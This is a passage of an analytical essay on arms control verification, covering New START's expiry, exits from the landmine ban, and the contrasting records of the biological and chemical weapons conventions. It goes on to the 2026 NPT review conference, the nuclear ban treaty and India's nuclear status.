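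Russia seems to have mostly kept to New START's limits. The US government thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but judged "with high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The two countries had already used the treaty's one permitted extension, of five years. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered.

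American objections concerned both Russia's compliance record and what the treaty left out. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage". He also argued that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reports. China's ambassador for disarmament replied that his country would not join negotiations at this stage because the two largest arsenals had to shrink first.

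When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia could not agree on whether they had an understanding to keep observing it. *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (Axios, 2026) reported that envoys meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed to observe the terms for at least six months. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to Fortune (2026). *No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits* reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, later denied knowing of any such agreement.

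Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. This conditional statement is the nearest thing to a replacement, and the United States has promised nothing in return. In late September, Peskov said that talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). No negotiations had started by December, even after the Shenzhen summit, according to the Arms Control Association.

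The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but they have to guess how many warheads these carry. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles, and the United States has spare warheads too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* expects both countries to assume the worst about each other's plans.

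*The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China start by each pledging to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, which satellites can see. The United States had 659 and Russia had 540 in the last figures the two exchanged, from September 2022. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, so none of the three would have to dismantle anything. The pledge would need no inspectors and no Senate vote. Lewis admits that it would not limit warheads, so all three could add them without breaking it. It might slow the building of new missiles while the governments talked, roughly as the naval treaties slowed the building of battleships.

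### Leaving the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Poland had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016, according to Sandboxx. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty because the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown.

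The three Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025 and planned to start making anti-personnel mines with Finland's help, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

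None of the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty accused another member of cheating. They left because they feared Russia, which had never joined and had used mines widely in Ukraine. Inspections could not have helped, because the treaty did not bind Russia. The withdrawals also followed democratic procedure. Parliaments in all five countries, which are supposed to hold governments to their promises, voted for them.

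The mine ban treaty's exit clause may have led some countries to leave sooner. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, therefore could not lawfully leave when it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The clause stops governments from dropping the ban during a war, when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also encourages those that fear invasion to leave in peacetime, before they know whether they will need mines.

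An analysis on ReliefWeb argues that the exits from the mine ban treaty are more about showing resolve than adding a useful defence, and that the mines may harm a country's own citizens more than an invader. China Daily's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, gave deterrence and defence as the reasons. Showing resolve can be a form of deterrence, since a visible willingness to use mines may discourage an attack.

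Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria. The five countries that left the mine ban are not to blame, since they were still members for almost all of that year. Their exits matter more as a precedent, because if democracies can leave a ban out of fear of a neighbour, governments they distrust can give the same reason for leaving other treaties.

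### What a list of failures can show

Set side by side, the cases do not support the idea that better inspection would have saved most agreements.

| Case | Main causes of failure | Would better checking have saved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922–36 | Changed interests and nationalist politics in Japan | No |
| Geneva conference, 1932–34 | British refusal of inspection; then a new German government | Perhaps in 1932, not after Hitler took power |
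| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Distrust over who went first; Stalin's decision to build a bomb | Probably not |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Distrust, made worse by spying; American wish to remove Saddam | Only if Washington had accepted the results |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Changed American interests | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Changed Russian and American interests; weak checking after 2001 | It could have settled the facts, but Russia would still have wanted the missile |
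| Open Skies, 1992–2021 | Distrust; American domestic politics | No |
| New START, 2010–26 | War in Ukraine; American concern about China | No |
| Landmine ban, exits of 2025–26 | Fear of a country outside the treaty | No |

This does not refute Coe and Vaynman's theory, which is mainly about why states never reach an agreement. Most of the agreements in the table were reached and later ended. Governments presumably avoided signing agreements they could not check, so the ones they did sign were more likely to fail for other reasons.

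Historians also write more about collapse than about routine compliance. Suppose that 15 of 100 agreements failed, and that 12 of those 15 faced strong opposition at home. If 68 of the 85 successes faced it too, the rate of opposition is 80% in both groups, so opposition doesn't explain why some agreements failed and others didn't. Someone who read only about the 15 failures could mistake it for a cause.

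Some of the successes are easy to miss. Britain and the United States agreed in 1817 to keep nearly all their warships off the Great Lakes, and the agreement is still in force. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and Perkovich notes that the two countries exchange lists of these facilities. Both agreements require little of the parties, which may be why they have lasted. Several of the failures also looked like successes earlier. A historian would have counted the naval treaty as a success in 1930 and the INF Treaty as one in 2000.

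Case histories are most useful for showing what officials feared and when, which regressions cannot do. British cabinet papers show that ministers were worried about France, and Saddam's tapes show that he feared a coup. But researchers have such records for only some cases. Britain opened its archives after decades, and Iraq's records became available because an invading army seized them. Nobody outside the Kremlin has comparable records of why Russia built the 9M729 missile, so explanations of that decision rely much more on guesswork.

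## Biological and chemical weapons compared: a treaty without inspectors and one with them

Better inspection would not have saved most of those agreements, but they differ in too many other ways to show what inspectors achieve. The bans on biological and chemical weapons allow a closer comparison. Governments long treated poison and disease as one subject, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of both in war. The two later treaties have nearly the same members, about 190 each, but only the chemical one has inspectors. The comparison is imperfect, because negotiators may have given inspectors to the treaty whose compliance was easier to check.

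### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans any biological agent or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that has no peaceful or protective justification, along with the means of delivering it as a weapon. A company may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, and an army may keep a little to test its masks. The treaty uses this "general purpose criterion" instead of a list of forbidden germs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the criterion covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so new science does not make the ban obsolete.

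An inspector would therefore have to judge a laboratory's purpose, and its dual-use equipment would reveal little about that, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, an essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington. James Lewis's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that some early proposals even considered restricting breweries, whose tanks can also grow biological agents for weapons.

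American and British officials doubted that anyone could verify such a rule, and the Soviet Union would not have admitted inspectors. The officials also thought that a state would gain little by cheating. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, because germs were unreliable in battle and the United States had nuclear weapons for retaliation. The gain from cheating, *G* in the earlier formula, looked so small that nobody insisted on a high *p*. A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

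### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders valued biological weapons enough to expand their programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and drug plants. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on plague, smallpox, anthrax and other diseases. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have tested that assumption.

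In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Anthrax does infect livestock, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found the Soviet explanation plausible. The cause remained in dispute for thirteen years, until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory.

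Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the wider programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Soviet sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms, but they saw test chambers that were hard to explain as civilian equipment, and a technician in Siberia mentioned work on smallpox. The visitors left convinced that Pasechnik was right. Soviet experts toured American sites that December. Alibek, who was on the team, wrote that he saw no sign of an American weapons programme but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report describing one.

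In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites and to work out terms for visiting military ones. Western teams returned to Russia, and Russian inspectors went to Pfizer plants. The three governments never agreed on access to military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia wanted equal access to Western sites, while the Western governments mainly wanted to see sites where they thought the Soviet programme had survived. Outsiders have still not inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories, and the US State Department has said since 2021 that it believes Russia has an offensive programme.

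### The protocol of 2001

Members of the biological convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Each state would declare its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other work with dangerous germs.
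2. A new international organisation would choose some declared sites at random and visit them for up to two days, with two weeks' notice. The host would decide how much the visitors saw.
3. The organisation could ask a state to explain a declaration that looked wrong or incomplete.
4. A member could accuse another of cheating, and an elected council would vote on whether to send investigators.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He said it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would do little to deter cheats. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

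Drug companies understandably worried that inspections would expose trade secrets. A company may spend years finding the strain, growth medium and temperature that make a product profitable, and a visitor could learn some of this by taking a sample or remembering what they saw. American firms would also have received many of the visits because the country had so many sites to declare. Their trade association would accept investigations of specific accusations but opposed random visits.

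Biodefence officials had two reasons for secrecy. A list of the germs they were studying could show an enemy which ones American vaccines did not stop, and some of their projects resembled weapons work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax like one Russian scientists had reported. Officials called all of this defensive. Some American lawyers and arms controllers doubted that the bomblet was legal, since the treaty bans delivery devices with no exception for defence.

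Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Secrecy about biodefence had therefore given American citizens, as well as foreign governments, reason to wonder what was happening in biodefence laboratories.

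Mahley's other argument, that the protocol would not have caught cheats, has some force. Suppose that states declared 2,000 sites and inspectors made 100 random visits a year, giving each site a 5% chance of a visit. If inspectors saw through a cheat's cover story in one visit out of five, the yearly chance of exposure would be 1%, or about 10% over a decade. These numbers are invented, but the result is far below the one-in-four chance that deterred cheating in the first example above. Undeclared sites would face no random visits.

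Supporters could reply that random visits were only part of the design. The Soviet programme had used large plants with civilian cover, which Moscow would have had to declare or conceal. Intelligence agencies could have compared each declaration with their own information, then asked for an explanation or an investigation. The 1991 visits worked similarly, since the visitors already had a defector's account to check. The United States had also pressed for less intrusive visits and narrower declarations during the talks, so it rejected the text partly for weaknesses it had helped to create. The protocol would probably have made a large programme harder to hide but done little about a small one.

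### Declarations, inspections and the unused challenge

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after Moscow had accepted inspectors at its missile bases. The convention took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 500 staff, while the biological convention has a support office of about four people.

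Members of the chemical convention declare their weapons, weapons factories and relevant civilian industry. The treaty applies the same test of purpose as the biological one but adds lists of chemicals that inspectors can look for. The strictest list covers substances with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A less strict list includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Inspectors watched the destruction of declared weapons. In a normal year they also visit about 240 industrial sites, where they compare records with equipment and stocks. They can set their analysers to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that firms don't reveal their other products. American chemical companies helped to design these rules and hosted trial inspections, but the drug industry was much less willing to do the same for biology.

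The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, but it must offer some other way to answer the accusation.

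No member has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will be embarrassed and the other side will have an excuse to retaliate with its own challenge. The inspected state also has several days to remove evidence before the team gets inside. Fear of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but after nearly thirty years without one, a government could reasonably doubt that one will ever come.

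The routine system has a much better record. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The delay was mostly due to cost, technical problems and objections from people who lived near the plants.

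### Syria and the right to name culprits

Inspectors can count only what a state declares or what they find. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Within four weeks, UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used. Syria, threatened with American air strikes, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between Washington and Moscow and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed them by June 2014.

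Syrian forces continued their attacks, dropping chlorine, which inspectors could not confiscate because cities need it to purify water. In April 2017 Syrian forces also used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, which meant that the government had kept some or made more. OPCW specialists kept finding gaps in its declaration. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that there were more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

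At first the OPCW could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation with the power to identify culprits. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, called its methods unsound and vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the power to identify culprits. Russia and its supporters objected that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the vote had politicised a technical body.

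The objection has some force, because a member may cooperate less with an inspectorate that has accused it. But leaving the question to the Security Council would have given Russia control over findings about its ally. The new OPCW team blamed Syrian forces for a series of attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a small *L* for a government that was already killing its own citizens.

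Poisonings of individuals exposed another gap. In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but didn't say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia on other evidence. Russia, which had never declared a Novichok programme, denied involvement. Members added Novichoks to the treaty's lists in 2019.

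In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The following year 45 members sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning, but none requested a challenge inspection. Britain has relied on sanctions instead. In July 2026 it imposed them on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury agent and another chemical that it believes killed Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

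The same dispute extends to the war in Ukraine. In a July 2025 statement listed by IDSA (2025), an Indian research institute, British officials accused Russia of using chemical weapons on the front line, which Russia denies. The OPCW has found CS, a tear gas that the treaty forbids in warfare, in samples from Ukrainian positions, but it did not say in its reports who had used it.

### Biological talks up to December 2026

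In 2022 Russia charged that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. It called a formal meeting of the biological weapons treaty's members, where American and Ukrainian experts rebutted the charge before delegations from 89 countries, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022). Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Few governments believed the charge, but no inspectorate existed that could have visited the laboratories and reported what was in them. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the episode among the reasons that the treaty's members returned to verification later in 2022.

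They set up a working group to strengthen the convention in seven areas, including scientific advice, aid to poorer members and compliance. The group decides by consensus. By the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had provisionally agreed about 93.5% of the text of a final report, but any of them can withdraw agreement to any part until they adopt the whole report. The same source identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations raising objections in recent sessions.

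The members agree mainly that they should keep discussing verification. The report would recommend that the 2027 review conference set up another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. They disagree about its scope. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit it to the bans on making and keeping biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including the promise of peaceful scientific cooperation, which matters to countries that have trouble buying equipment. In August the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, while India wanted any system to apply equally to everyone. Facilitators had settled much of the remaining wording by the end of the August session.

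The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to The Brussels Times, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in a message to the session that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science. The draft would create such a body, which may prove more useful than the verification clause because it would start work sooner.

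### The American proposal for an AI checking system

The American position had seemed to change on 23 September 2025, when Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought diplomats should treat the speech as a rare sign of political interest, whatever its technical merits. AI could scan public information for hints of a secret programme, or help countries with few staff complete the voluntary reports that members exchange.

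Very little came of the proposal. It took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the government published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. American diplomats submitted no working paper to the talks that December but held a lunchtime event instead. The first question on the event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, suggested that AI might improve the voluntary reports, flag worrying research and help to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI, and the speakers sidestepped a question about how to maintain confidence in such a system.

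Russia praised the American idea in September. In December, however, its procedural objections limited the annual meeting of members, which should have discussed such ideas, to one day, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

Even a detailed plan would have had to address access to facilities and purchase records. Software can detect that a country has bought more fermenters than its published research seems to need, but it can't determine whether they contain vaccine, and it has little to analyse if the government keeps its purchases secret. The country that supplied the software would also influence what counted as suspicious. "Everyone can trust" is therefore the hardest part of Trump's sentence to achieve, and a rival would presumably want to inspect the software, its data and its errors before accepting an accusation based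 on it.

### Inspectors or chemistry?

Some of the contrast comes from the materials. An army that wants to use gas in war must make and store tonnes of it beforehand. Germs multiply, so a state could keep a few vials and a vaccine plant and grow a weapon in weeks. The destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons has no real biological equivalent, and the United States destroyed its biological stocks by 1973 without inspectors. A biological attack is also easier to pass off as a natural outbreak, because people can catch anthrax from cattle, whereas sarin in a victim's blood must have been manufactured.

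If materials explained everything, inspectors would achieve nothing with germs and always succeed with chemicals. They did neither.

| | Outsiders had little access | Outsiders had substantial access |
|---|---|---|
| Germs | Sverdlovsk: cause in dispute for 13 years | Soviet sites in 1991 and Iraq in 1991–95: visitors found strong signs of hidden programmes |
| Chemicals | Novichok programme: never declared, and its products later used to kill | Declared stockpiles: destroyed; Syria: most stocks removed, but some hidden and attacks continued |

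In Iraq, UN inspectors found import records for nearly 39 tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme, but it did not admit filling bombs and missile warheads with them until after Saddam's son-in-law defected that August. A programme large enough for war needs supplies, buildings and staff, which are harder to hide than the germs themselves. An ordinary treaty body would do worse than these inspectors, who had unusual advantages. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the visitors to the Soviet Union had Pasechnik's account.

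Routine inspections did not prevent attacks with chlorine or Novichok, the chemical cases that most resemble biology. Chlorine is too useful to ban, and a perfume bottle can hold enough Novichok to kill many people. This suggests that a biological inspectorate modelled on the OPCW could not give states much confidence that their neighbours had no small weapons programme, and American officials were largely right about that in 2001.

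They gave too little weight to what happens after an accusation. Investigators needed only weeks to establish that someone had used sarin at Ghouta, and their successors eventually named the forces behind later chemical attacks. Biological weapons investigations lack a similar record much more because of institutions than because of science. The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but they would have no right to enter a laboratory accused of making weapons or leaking them. In 1979, a small permanent team with that right would have had a fair chance of disproving the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, because the victims' families and doctors were still there to question.

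Such a team would also need rules that stopped an accused state from blocking it. OPCW members could outvote Syria and Russia, but the biological talks need the consent of every delegation. Under such rules, the United States might also be outvoted over a biodefence laboratory it would rather not show, which may partly explain why it prefers a narrow mandate.

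## How excluded states judge the rules: votes, speeches, surveys and exits

In the biological weapons talks, any delegation can block a decision, however weak its country is. States under rules written by others can usually only vote against a rule at the UN, denounce it, refuse further obligations or leave. A government risks little by voting or speaking against a rule, so its votes and speeches are hard to interpret. A diplomat who calls a treaty unjust may believe it, want a reactor on better terms, or both.

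A government's complaint about a rule is more likely to be sincere if the government has given something up for it, such as trade or foreign fuel, and keeps complaining after the rule begins to work in its favour. An insincere complaint can still be correct, but it is a poor guide to what the state will do next, because the state may drop it for a better offer.

### The promise in Article VI

Under the NPT, non-nuclear members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. India, Sweden and others wanted firmer terms in the 1960s, but Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors.

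The nuclear powers can point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Critics reply that the cuts have stopped. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that spending on nuclear arsenals reached $118.8 billion in 2025, up 19% in a year.

The wording has also caused legal disputes. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce this duty in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the others had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. The judges dismissed all three in 2016 without deciding whether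 any state had broken the promise. They split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

Non-nuclear members had more leverage before 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term was ending and its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Making it permanent lowered *L* in the earlier formula for the nuclear powers, because the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. The test-ban treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, and Israel and the United States have stayed away from UN talks on a Middle East zone.

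### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their eleventh conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On the first day the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The five nuclear powers quarrelled about one another's arsenals, but the Arms Control Association reports that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators removed or weakened, including:

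- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that the treaty's permanent extension does not let the five keep their weapons permanently
- criticism of states that are modernising or enlarging their arsenals
- a successor to New START, and promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- human control over nuclear weapons

Non-nuclear states won at least one of these disputes. The United States tried to delete language supporting the test-ban treaty, but most other members kept it in.

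Some deletions protected particular governments. Two paragraphs, one on North Korea's weapons and one on safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, were deleted, apparently because Russia objected. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the last day, reports that a paragraph on nuclear sharing, such as the basing of American bombs in Europe, was also deleted. Earlier drafts had required the five nuclear powers to report on their progress in interactive sessions in every review cycle, where they would have had to answer questions from the states to which they had made the promise. The version that appeared at midnight before the last day reduced this to one cycle and a "private plenary".

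By then one paragraph was still in brackets because states disputed its statement that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text to the meeting, which would have forced the United States or Iran to block it publicly. No state therefore formally blocked it. The American delegate said that the United States would have joined a consensus and that Iran had held the members "hostage". Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and that the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to disarm was a "manifest violation" of the treaty.

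Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's failure on both the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament. The resistance seems to have contributed indirectly, because weak promises on disarmament made many governments stop caring whether the conference succeeded. Ireland complained on behalf of six non-nuclear states that they had been flexible and the nuclear powers had not, and Elbahtimy found "widespread indifference" to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters. The conference ended without agreement after the American–Iranian dispute over the treatment of a single country kept the draft from being put forward.

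The two previous conferences had also failed over specific disputes. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. The treaty remains in force, and members will review it again in 2031. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear powers against assuming that other states would keep their promises while the five neglected their own.

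### A ban without the nuclear powers

Many non-nuclear states had already written the equal rule they wanted. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its members to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has been in force since January 2021 and makes no exception for the five. An armed state can join if it removes its weapons from service and destroys them by a deadline. The text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) requires members to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible end of the weapons programme. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the procedure has not been tried.

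Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In a joint declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join, according to the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also adopted nine decisions by consensus. One creates a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but members postponed the trust fund that would pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports.

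The ban treaty's members reached consensus in five days, while the NPT's members failed to reach it in four weeks. Agreement was easier because governments that rely on nuclear weapons had not joined the ban treaty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons counts 101 states that have signed or joined it, in a message published in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). That is a majority of the world's states, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

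Most of these states give up little by joining the treaty, since they have no bomb and no ally that promises to use one for them. Japan would give up more, because it depends on American nuclear protection. Although its atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, its government did not attend the treaty's 2025 meeting, even as an observer, Arms Control Today reports. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived Hiroshima as a girl, criticised the government for staying away again in 2026. A country's alliances therefore predict its position better than its experience of nuclear weapons does.

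The members can still be sincere. South Africa, which presided over the conference, had destroyed its own small arsenal, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil after decades of nuclear tests there. But although the members condemn the NPT as unequal, none has left it in protest. They continue to obey it, probably because it also restrains their neighbours.

### India outside the treaty

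India went further and faced consequences for it. It refused to sign the NPT in 1968, four years after China's first nuclear test and six years after losing a border war to China. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water, and India had received both on the understanding that it would use them for peaceful purposes.

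India could argue that a peaceful explosion kept that promise, but the suppliers disagreed. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and seven exporting states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published a list of sensitive equipment in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if those states put all their nuclear material under safeguards. India would not do that, so it lost access to most foreign reactors and uranium for decades.

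India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the decision that autumn in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The five recognised powers say that nuclear deterrence keeps them safe.
2. If deterrence works for them, nothing about India makes it fail there.
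3. India has nuclear-armed neighbours and no ally's nuclear protection.
4. By extending the NPT permanently in 1995, its members made the division between the five and everyone else permanent too.
5. So the world must either disarm or accept that India has the same right to security as the five.

Anyone who accepts premise 1 will find premise 2 hard to answer. A defender of the NPT can say that each additional arsenal brings new risks of accident, theft and miscalculation, so a rule against newcomers is reasonable even if the date that separates them from the five is arbitrary. That is a reason for India not to have the bomb, but it doesn't justify France having one. India's argument is also awkward for India, because Pakistan, which tested its own weapons that same month, could use it word for word.

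India's later conduct suggests that it objected more to its place in the system than to the system itself. In 2005 the Bush administration, which wanted India as a partner against China's growing power, offered to restore nuclear trade. The suppliers had to agree unanimously, and Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others resisted until September 2008, when they gave way under heavy American pressure. India promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing and to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards.

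Critics pointed out that foreign uranium could help the weapons programme even if none of it went into a weapon. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations burn all of it. If it imports 200 tonnes for them, it can use 200 tonnes of its own for bombs without breaking any safeguard. Supporters answered that India was a democracy with a good record of not exporting nuclear technology, and that some inspection was better than none. Both claims were reasonable, but a country that had renounced the bomb could see that India had kept its bombs and received most of the benefits of membership.

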